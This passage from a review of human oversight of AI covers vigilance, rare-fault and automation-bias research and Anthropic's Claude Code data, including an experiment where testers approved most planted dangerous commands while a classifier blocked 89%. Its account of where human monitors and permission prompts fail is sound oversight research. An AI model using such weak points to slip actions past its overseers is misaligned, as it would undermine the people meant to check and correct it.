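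In the second experiment, participants rated false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest, more mildly (79) than plausible misses (65). The difference disappeared when the person or object was further from the train.

It is unclear why plausible misses got better ratings than implausible ones. Participants may have judged the AI by what they could see themselves. But the people who were hard to see were also usually further away, which would give a train more time to brake. Many implausible misses also involved someone the AI had detected and then lost, which may have looked worse than detecting someone late.

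Forgiving plausible misses is risky for an overseer, because a person who is hard for the AI to see is probably hard for the overseer to see too. Human checking therefore protects least against these misses. Müller's participants could compare the images at their own pace, and the experiments measured their opinion of the AI rather than how closely they would check it afterwards.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

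Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has data on what people do as they gain experience over many sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code showed a permission prompt before each action by default. Users could instead let it carry out all actions without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and they could interrupt it while it was working.

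People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step as a new user to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of its later data fits this view. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that people who seemed expert in the task got 12 actions from the agent per instruction, compared with 5 for novices. Sessions with at least intermediate users ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, the expertise ratings describe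 how well someone knows the task, not how much experience they have with the agent. A session counted as a success can also leave a fault in the code.

The same figures could also mean that people are checking less. A user who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt and has no need to interrupt. Suppose each turn brings up five permission prompts, and the user has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one. That user intervenes in 14% of turns without interrupting. If the same user then switches to full auto-approve and interrupts 9% of turns, they interrupt more often but intervene in fewer turns overall.

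Many interruptions also had little to do with faults. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The most experienced group also leaves out everyone who gave up on the product, probably including many of the users who trusted it least.

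Later evidence suggests people relax their checking of individual actions, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they still examine the larger decisions.

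Both interpretations may well be right, since a user can stop reading routine prompts and look harder at plans and results. But users who direct their attention well should also supervise difficult work more closely, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. The agent checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks, which may reduce the need for users to interrupt.

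To separate the two interpretations, researchers would need to know which turns were faulty. Suppose one turn in ten contains a serious fault. A user who interrupts half of the faulty turns and 4.4% of the sound ones would interrupt about 9% of turns overall. A user who can't tell faulty turns from sound ones, and interrupts 9% of each, would have the same overall rate.

Researchers could find the faults by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of sessions, or plant some themselves. They could then follow the same users over time on tasks of similar difficulty, counting rejected prompts as well as interruptions. If users had learned which actions to check, they would catch at least as large a share of the faults as before while checking fewer actions. If they had just become less careful, that share would fall and more faults would surface after the session.

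Such a study would describe a somewhat different product today. In August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review of actions the default in Claude Code, so many new users no longer start by approving each step.

### Faults the overseer never hears about

Participants in the picture-recognition and belief-updating experiments could tell after every trial whether the system had been right. Guo and Yang's model assumes the same, which they list as a limitation. In their example, a household robot fails to update the calendar after a doctor moves an appointment, and the elderly person it reminds finds out only on arriving at the surgery. An overseer who approves a faulty output may never find out, and will then remember it as a success.

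If overseers count every output as a success unless they notice a fault, the failure rate they see is:

visible failure rate = true failure rate × share of outputs checked × hit rate

The table shows the effect when a system fails 10% of the time and an overseer catches 60% of the faults in the outputs they check. It leaves out false alarms. The last two columns give long-run trust in Guo and Yang's model, first with equal weights and then with the weights of 2 and 5 used earlier.

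| Share of outputs checked | Visible failure rate | Trust, equal weights | Trust, failures count 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6% | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With complete feedback, an overseer who gives failures extra weight would end up with trust of 0.78, well below the system's true success rate of 0.90. When the same overseer checks only half of the outputs, trust settles above 0.90, because missing some failures raises trust more than giving extra weight to the others lowers it. If growing trust leads the overseer to check less, they find fewer faults and their trust grows further.

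Less checking also makes a change in the system harder to notice. If the true failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, an overseer who checks a fifth of the outputs goes from seeing one fault in about 83 outputs to one in about 42. An overseer who mainly remembers the last few outputs will hardly notice the difference.

Overseers can avoid part of this problem by recording only the outputs they check. In the example, if the overseer chose outputs at random, the recorded failure rate would be 6% however many were checked. That figure would still leave out the faults the overseer misses, and it would be less certain with fewer checks.

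Some faults are discovered later. A patient with a missed bleed may return to the hospital, and a rejected applicant may appeal. Severe faults are probably more likely than mild ones to be discovered this way, but the person who learns of the fault may not be the one who approved the output. Unless the hospital tells the radiologist that the patient returned, the radiologist's trust in the tool stays the same.

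Without feedback, people can also continue to trust a system too little. An overseer who rejects a system's outputs without looking will never learn how many were right, while one who distrusts the system but checks its outputs carefully will gather the evidence to correct that distrust. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback on a model's performance fell back on rules of thumb, which could lead them to rely on the model too much or too little.

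## Missing rare faults and tiring over time

An overseer who rarely learns about missed faults can end up trusting a system too much. Two other effects make people miss things even in laboratory tasks with no AI system to trust. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer (the *prevalence effect*), and they get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch (the *vigilance decrement*).

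A radiologist who isn't tired can still miss a bad report because almost every report is good, and a guard can start to miss even fairly common events after an hour of watching. Many overseers face both rare faults and long shifts, so it is hard to tell why they missed a particular fault.

### Rare weapons and rare hazards

In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. People missed a considerably larger share of the weapons when 2% of the bags contained one than when 50% did (recounted in Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). This was mainly because they needed more evidence before calling something a weapon (a stricter criterion, c), rather than because they were less able to tell weapons from other objects (lower sensitivity, d′).

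People can miss 30–40% of targets that appear on only 1–2% of trials (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010, *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*). Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening in North America, where about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have the disease (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*).

The effect also appears with moving scenes. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe had 16 licensed drivers watch dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and say whether there was a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road. The drivers missed 18.2% of hazards when half the clips contained one and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. The criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while sensitivity hardly changed (2.31 and 2.53).

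Becoming stricter is a reasonable response to rare targets. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion for these drivers when 4% of clips contain a hazard is ln 24 / 2.53, or about 1.3. They moved in the right direction but not quite far enough. The session with rare hazards had 20 hazards in 500 clips. If the drivers had kept their error rates from the other session, they would have missed about 4 hazards and raised about 41 false alarms. They actually missed about 8 and raised about 7, so they made about 15 mistakes instead of 45.

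That trade-off was worthwhile only if missing a hazard is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, which is hardly true on a road. Someone overseeing an AI system who requires more evidence before reporting a fault as faults become rarer may likewise make fewer mistakes overall but miss more of the harmful faults.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large difference. Sensitivity was lower by 0.13, which is compatible with no difference. The criterion rose more when the gap in prevalence was larger. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

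The true average shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish mainly their striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

### Stopping early and answering too fast

Someone searching a bag also has to decide when to stop. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people have a quitting threshold, a point at which they give up and answer that nothing is there, and that they reach it sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies support this. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research, reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each X-ray when targets are rare.

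Quitting early differs from being strict, because a searcher has no evidence about an object they never looked at. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 200 AI-written reports may read only the summary of the next one, and will then miss a fault on page nine however lenient their criterion is. Early quitting should therefore lower sensitivity (d′), and Lyu and colleagues suggest it as a reason for the modest falls in d′ in some of their conditions. Since Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall on average, early quitting probably accounts for less of the effect than the stricter criterion does, at least in laboratory searches.

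People may also see the target but press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses of rare targets were hasty errors like this, and that people caught them when they could correct their last answer. But when Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers correct their last answer, the drivers still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones. An undo button might let people reverse some reflexive approvals of an AI system's actions, but it wouldn't remove the prevalence effect.

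### How feedback changes the effect

Feedback on whether each answer was right tends to make the prevalence effect worse. Lyu and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, but only 10% of the next 400 did. Each person did the task once with feedback after every dot and once without. The researchers analysed results from 51 people after excluding some participants for invalid data.

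Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer of the doubtful dots blue than before if they got feedback, and more if they did not. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had already done the task with feedback did not become more lenient without it. They seemed to carry over the strictness they had learned.

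Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter to avoid them. Without feedback, people notice only that they keep answering "not blue", so they may suspect they have become too strict and start answering "blue" in more doubtful cases.

Kosovicheva and colleagues found that removing feedback did not make drivers more lenient, but it did remove most of the difference between rare and common hazards:

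| Arrangement | Hazards missed when 50% of clips had one | Hazards missed when 4% had one |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| No feedback after clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| Feedback on missed hazards only | 16.1% | 25.6% |

Most overseers get much less feedback than this. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much rare faults affect them, as Caruso and colleagues warn about applied searches in general. However, the feedback overseers do get is often lopsided, because somebody usually complains when a reviewer blocks a sound output, but a faulty output that the reviewer approves may never be discovered. This is the reverse of the last row in the table, and would presumably lead reviewers to adopt a stricter criterion for flagging faults, though Kosovicheva and colleagues didn't test it.

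Warning people does not seem to help much. In another experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues, 32 drivers missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did. Half of the drivers had read a warning that people often miss rare events, but this made no significant difference. Each driver saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that being aware of a bias, as Article 14 requires for automation bias, does much to protect people from it.

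In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also raised false alarms. Organisations use a similar idea when they seed known faults into an overseer's work.

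Changing the question reviewers are asked may be an easier remedy. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, in which people picked the item most similar to a target on every trial, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Code reviewers could similarly be asked to name the riskiest line in every change, which would at least make it harder to stop reading early. The experiments did not involve anything like code, so this is only a suggestion.

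### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated. He built a laboratory version of the job, described in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). A hand moved around a blank clock face in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

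Mackworth published the results in 1948. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research that followed, he also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline.

Part of the decline may be the prevalence effect developing gradually. People often begin a watch expecting more signals than there will be, especially if signals were frequent in training. As they learn how rare signals are, they become stricter about what counts as one and detect fewer. Klein and Feltmate describe the psychologist A. Craig's analysis of 30 published studies, which strongly supported this account. If the account is right, people would miss more signals over time even if they weren't getting tired.

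But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A telephone call doesn't change what an observer knows about how often the clock hand jumps, so if detection recovers afterwards, the observer's attention had probably declined.

### Sensitivity, strictness or lapses

Researchers began to apply signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and soon disagreed. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became stricter over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became less sensitive. Jerison and Pickett stressed a simpler possibility that year, that observers sometimes stop attending to the display.

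Parasuraman offered a partial reconciliation in 1979. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, by 0.71 standard deviations on average.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these falls were not real. Observers in vigilance tasks raise very few false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a stricter criterion can then look like lost sensitivity. Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 3 throughout and judges 200 harmless events in each half of a watch. If the criterion rises from 1.5 to 2, the hit rate falls from 50% to 31%, but the observer will probably raise no false alarms in either half. If so, the usual correction for a count of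 zero gives an estimated d′ of 2.8 in the first half and 2.3 in the second, although the true d′ is still 3.

To get around this problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. Some of the other words were lures, which named creatures without four legs and produced more false alarms than words for ordinary objects did. When the researchers compared only the lures and the targets, they found that observers became stricter over time but not less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that false alarms near zero can create an apparent loss of sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to conclude that real losses never happen. They note that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the earlier research.

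Lapses in attention also distort the measures. An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 0 has a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If their mind wanders during a fifth of the events and they never respond to those, the rates fall to 62% and 18%. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.2 and a criterion of 0.3. The observer appears to have become less sensitive and stricter, although their sensitivity and criterion didn't change while they were paying attention.

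### Psychometric curves

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate are only two numbers, which is too few to measure sensitivity, strictness and lapses separately. Researchers can get more information by using signals of different strengths and plotting how often a person responds at each one. The resulting psychometric curve is usually S-shaped. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model that gives such a curve. In terms of oversight, it is:

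probability of a flag = (1 − lapse rate) × Φ[(strength − criterion) / noise] + lapse rate × guess rate

The criterion is the fault strength at which an attentive person flags half the outputs. The noise is the random error in that person's judgement, and the guess rate is the chance of flagging an output during a lapse. A stricter criterion moves the curve towards stronger faults. More noise, meaning lower sensitivity, makes the curve less steep. If the person never flags outputs during lapses, the lapses lower the curve's maximum.

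The table starts with an overseer who has a criterion of 2, noise of 1 and no lapses, then changes one feature at a time. A strength of 0 means the output is sound.

| Share flagged at a strength of: | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 2% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Stricter (criterion 3) | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Less sensitive (noise 2) | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Lapses (14% of outputs, never flagged) | 2% | 43% | 84% | 86% |

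If the organisation tested this overseer only with faults of strength 4, the hit rate would fall from 98% to 84% in all three cases. Testing with the full range of strengths would show clear differences between the cases. An attentive overseer flags nearly all of the most obvious faults even when strict, so misses of these faults point to lapses. The distinction matters because breaks may reduce lapses but probably do little for someone who has decided to flag only near-certain faults.

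McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared curves from the first and last parts of a visual task that 99 young adults performed. They found evidence that people became stricter, less sensitive and more prone to lapses.

Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, then applied the method to existing data from 553 people, whose task included noticing when an arrow was slightly out of place. They found clear changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity. An earlier analysis of the same data, using an older measure of sensitivity, had found a highly significant decline in sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants lost sensitivity because their memory of the standard they had to compare against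 faded.

Two later papers, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* and *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, also attribute the decline to a stricter criterion, more lapses and changes in guessing. On this evidence, lost sensitivity is possible but not typical. But most of the tasks have been short and visual, and an overseer who must keep a long list of rules in mind may be more like McCarley and Yamani's participants.

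Feedback seems to help with the vigilance decrement, although it can strengthen the prevalence effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which people who received periodic feedback kept up their hit rate and became less strict over time than those who received none. Sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations with feedback and 1.09 without, though these figures come from hit and false-alarm rates and could partly reflect lapses. An occasional summary may keep people trying without reminding them after every item how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of such summaries on the prevalence effect, but their data on this all came from one publication.

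### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic's planted-command experiment, reported in August 2026, tested how people respond to Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but they didn't know on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

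The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, which reviews the agent's actions in the product's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two blocked a command, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

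| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

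The drop from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but it explains little of the overall result. If testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would still have missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so whatever made them approve so many was already affecting them near the start.

The drop may not be due to tiring, either. Anthropic doesn't report assigning testers at random to see the dangerous command early or late. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful ones. Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 3%, however many prompts they have already seen. If 64% of the early group and 10% of the late group were careful, the early group would catch 17% and the late group 5% without anyone's attention slipping. Testers who saw the command late had also approved more harmless prompts, so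 they had more reason to think danger was rare.

Without the testers' false-alarm rate, we also cannot separate their sensitivity from their strictness. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, a hit rate of 13.6% would give a d′ of 0.8 and a criterion of 1.5. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would be 2.0 and the criterion 2.1. In that case, the testers would be fairly good at recognising danger but extremely reluctant to act on it.

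Lapses seem at least as likely. The commands were clearly dangerous, so they belong at the far end of a psychometric curve, where an attentive person should catch almost everything. Most testers were probably not reading the prompts closely, or did not understand the commands well enough to see the danger. If seven in ten of those who would have read the prompt early on had stopped reading by the fiftieth, that alone would account for the fall from 17% to 5%. Repeating the experiment with commands that ranged from harmless to disastrous would help separate these explanations.

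The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own projects, but knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what real users catch, and it could be too high or too low.

The comparison with the classifier is incomplete because, as with the testers, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for it in this experiment. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, but a buyer would need to know how much harmless work the classifier stops.

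### From the laboratory to AI outputs

In most vigilance experiments, a signal appears briefly, the task sets the pace, and the observer makes the same simple comparison hundreds of times. An AI-written report stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts vigilance tasks with medical screening in the same way, since experts can study each medical image for as long as they like. Reviewing reports one by one is therefore more like baggage search than Mackworth's clock task, and the findings on prevalence probably apply to it better than those on vigilance. Watching an agent's log scroll past is more like the clock task.

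Observers in most vigilance studies look for a difference in size, brightness or position, while someone checking an AI system's work has to understand what it means. Gyles and colleagues designed a task closer to this, in which people were asked to imagine monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the combination indicated malicious activity, which it did 20% of the time.

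The 180 participants analysed showed almost no decline over 12 minutes. Their estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but they also became slightly more accurate when they were paying attention, and their criterion stayed the same. Gyles and colleagues think the criterion may have held steady because the instructions gave people a number to remember, with normal activity averaging below 500 and malicious activity above it. A similarly clear written standard might help overseers keep a steady criterion, if their job allows for one.

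Other tasks with numbers have given very different results. Gyles and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which at most 2% of events were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. In a 1984 experiment, detection fell over time when the rule for spotting a signal was simple but rose when the rule was more complex. Later researchers have had trouble repeating that result. These studies don't support any general figure for how quickly an overseer's performance declines.

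Faults in AI outputs are also more varied than most laboratory targets, and overseers may not know what kind to expect. Variety alone probably doesn't prevent the prevalence effect, since the effect appeared in the driving experiments, where hazards ranged from animals to braking cars. But it may cause overseers who stop searching early to miss more faults, because there is no single place to look.

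A lapse in attention can also do more harm when an overseer spends less time on each output. A reviewer whose attention drifts for ten seconds while reading a twenty-minute report may miss a paragraph, but can go back to it. In the same ten seconds, a developer can approve several permission prompts, and the agent may have run the commands before the developer looks again.

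## Deferring to the system's answer

In most of the experiments on rare targets and long watches, people had to judge from the display alone. An overseer of an AI system usually also sees the system's answer, often before forming their own view. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking it. It can lead an overseer to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when a radiologist reports a bleed that isn't there because the CT tool marked one. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

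According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring complacency, most definitions of the term have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. A missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because an overseer whose job is to check one output in ten will miss faults in the other nine, however diligent they are.

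Automation bias can occur without complacency, as when a radiologist studies every scan but defers to the tool whenever it disagrees. A developer who leaves an agent unwatched for an hour may be complacent even if the agent never recommended anything. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the monitoring. Experts were prone to both, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

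Researchers call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This definition fits signal detection theory well, with over-reliance corresponding to misses and under-reliance to false alarms. An overseer who accepts a lot of incorrect advice may be unable to recognise it (low sensitivity), or may have doubts but be reluctant to overrule the system (a high criterion).

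### Why people defer

One explanation is anchoring, in which a number or answer that people have seen pulls their own judgement towards it. Researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist thinks 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 48%, they have given the AI's advice a weight of 0.4.

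Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts make such estimates for 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's help. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing inaccurate advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure strengthened the AI's influence and left the experts further from the truth, but it did not make switches from right to wrong more common.

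Some of those reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since the experts never repeated the task without it and people's estimates vary from one day to the next. Giving the AI about as much weight as oneself is not necessarily a mistake either. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is:

best weight on advice = variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of the system's errors)

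The most accurate weighted average of a person's estimate and the system's gives the system a weight of 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and 0.75 if the system's errors are independent of the person's and have a third of the variance. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and in their own experiment the AI improved the experts' performance overall. Anchoring is harmful when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

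People may also search less once they have an answer. A radiologist who reads a scan from scratch has to look everywhere, but one who starts from the tool's report can go to the marked region, find something that might be blood, and stop. This lowers sensitivity, as does quitting a visual search early.

Finally, people may be saving effort for good reason. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), a paper about AI in telecoms, gives the rule that checking is rational only if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. Leaving false alarms aside, that means:

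fault rate × hit rate × cost of a missed fault > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and catches 60% of faults, and each missed fault causes 100 minutes of extra work. Checking saves time on average if more than 8.3% of outputs are faulty. It is therefore sensible to check a system that fails 10% of the time and to stop checking when an update lowers that rate to 5%.

An overseer, though, often does the checking while someone else bears most of the harm from a missed fault. Suppose a reviewer loses 20 minutes to each missed fault, and a patient suffers harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes. Checking then saves the reviewer time only if the fault rate is above 42%, but the hospital, counting both losses, should want a check whenever the rate is above 0.8%. Apparent bias may then be a reasonable response to a badly designed job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)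 notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

Saving effort probably isn't the whole explanation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, as the rule predicts. But even with unreliable automation, they caught fewer than people who did the task by hand.

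### Choosing people on biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory AI. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay.

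The researchers then trained AI models to predict from an applicant's profile who would do well. The "generic" models, which used gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither gender nor nationality.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair AI and a third had a generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

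The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Even so, the AI affected their choices. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women. They showed no such preference when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic one, which also shifted their choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

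Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Following the AI was probably more beneficial in the study than it would be in practice, because the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants.

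Although the professionals treated both AIs alike, the experiment doesn't measure their sensitivity to discrimination or show a general reluctance to overrule AI. They were using the AI's recommendations to make decisions, not overseeing the AI, and nobody asked them to flag discriminatory recommendations. Their pay also depended on picking good performers, which the generic AI predicted better (about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one). The experiment does show that an AI's bias can affect decisions even when professionals know about it and are free to ignore it.

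The professionals also agreed with the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. They may not have trusted it selectively, because their own preferences influenced their choices just as much without an AI and would have led them to agree with a like-minded one more often anyway. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should build checks into the whole system instead of relying on individual overseers to prevent discrimination.

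Participants followed the AI much more closely in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington experiment. The 528 participants, all living in the United States, screened résumés for 16 occupations, yielding 1,526 usable scenarios. Each scenario had five male candidates: two White men, two equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one man who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three for interview, so they had to favour one group.

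A simulated AI gave either balanced recommendations or recommendations with a moderate or severe racial bias. The moderate bias imitated that of real language models. For high-status jobs, such as construction manager, the results were:

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
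| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Thinking the advice was poor did not reliably stop people from being influenced by it. Recommendations severely biased against White candidates for high-status jobs made even participants who rated the advice as poor about 45 percentage points less likely to favour those candidates.

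These participants were also advised decision-makers, and they were members of the public rather than professional recruiters. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong, and accepting the AI's suggestion was a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants' choices therefore show neither low sensitivity nor a high criterion. Each participant saw only one set of severely biased recommendations. A fair system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White men one time in six, so detecting the bias requires looking for a pattern across many decisions.

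Ties may also help explain why these participants followed the AI much more closely than the European professionals, whose applicants differed in education, income and interview score. The professionals had also just written down their own preferences and had money at stake. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

### Reviewing an answer that is wrong

Teachers who check a mark are closer to overseers, because they review an answer and can change it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct. For some teachers, it showed four correct parts, so the work deserved 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. For the others, it showed only one, so the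 work deserved 2 and the mark was too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be 3 points out. In the harsh case, teachers ended up 1.39 points out on average if they thought a colleague had given the mark and 1.59 if they thought an algorithm had. The gap is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties raises it to 0.30 points, or 22%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

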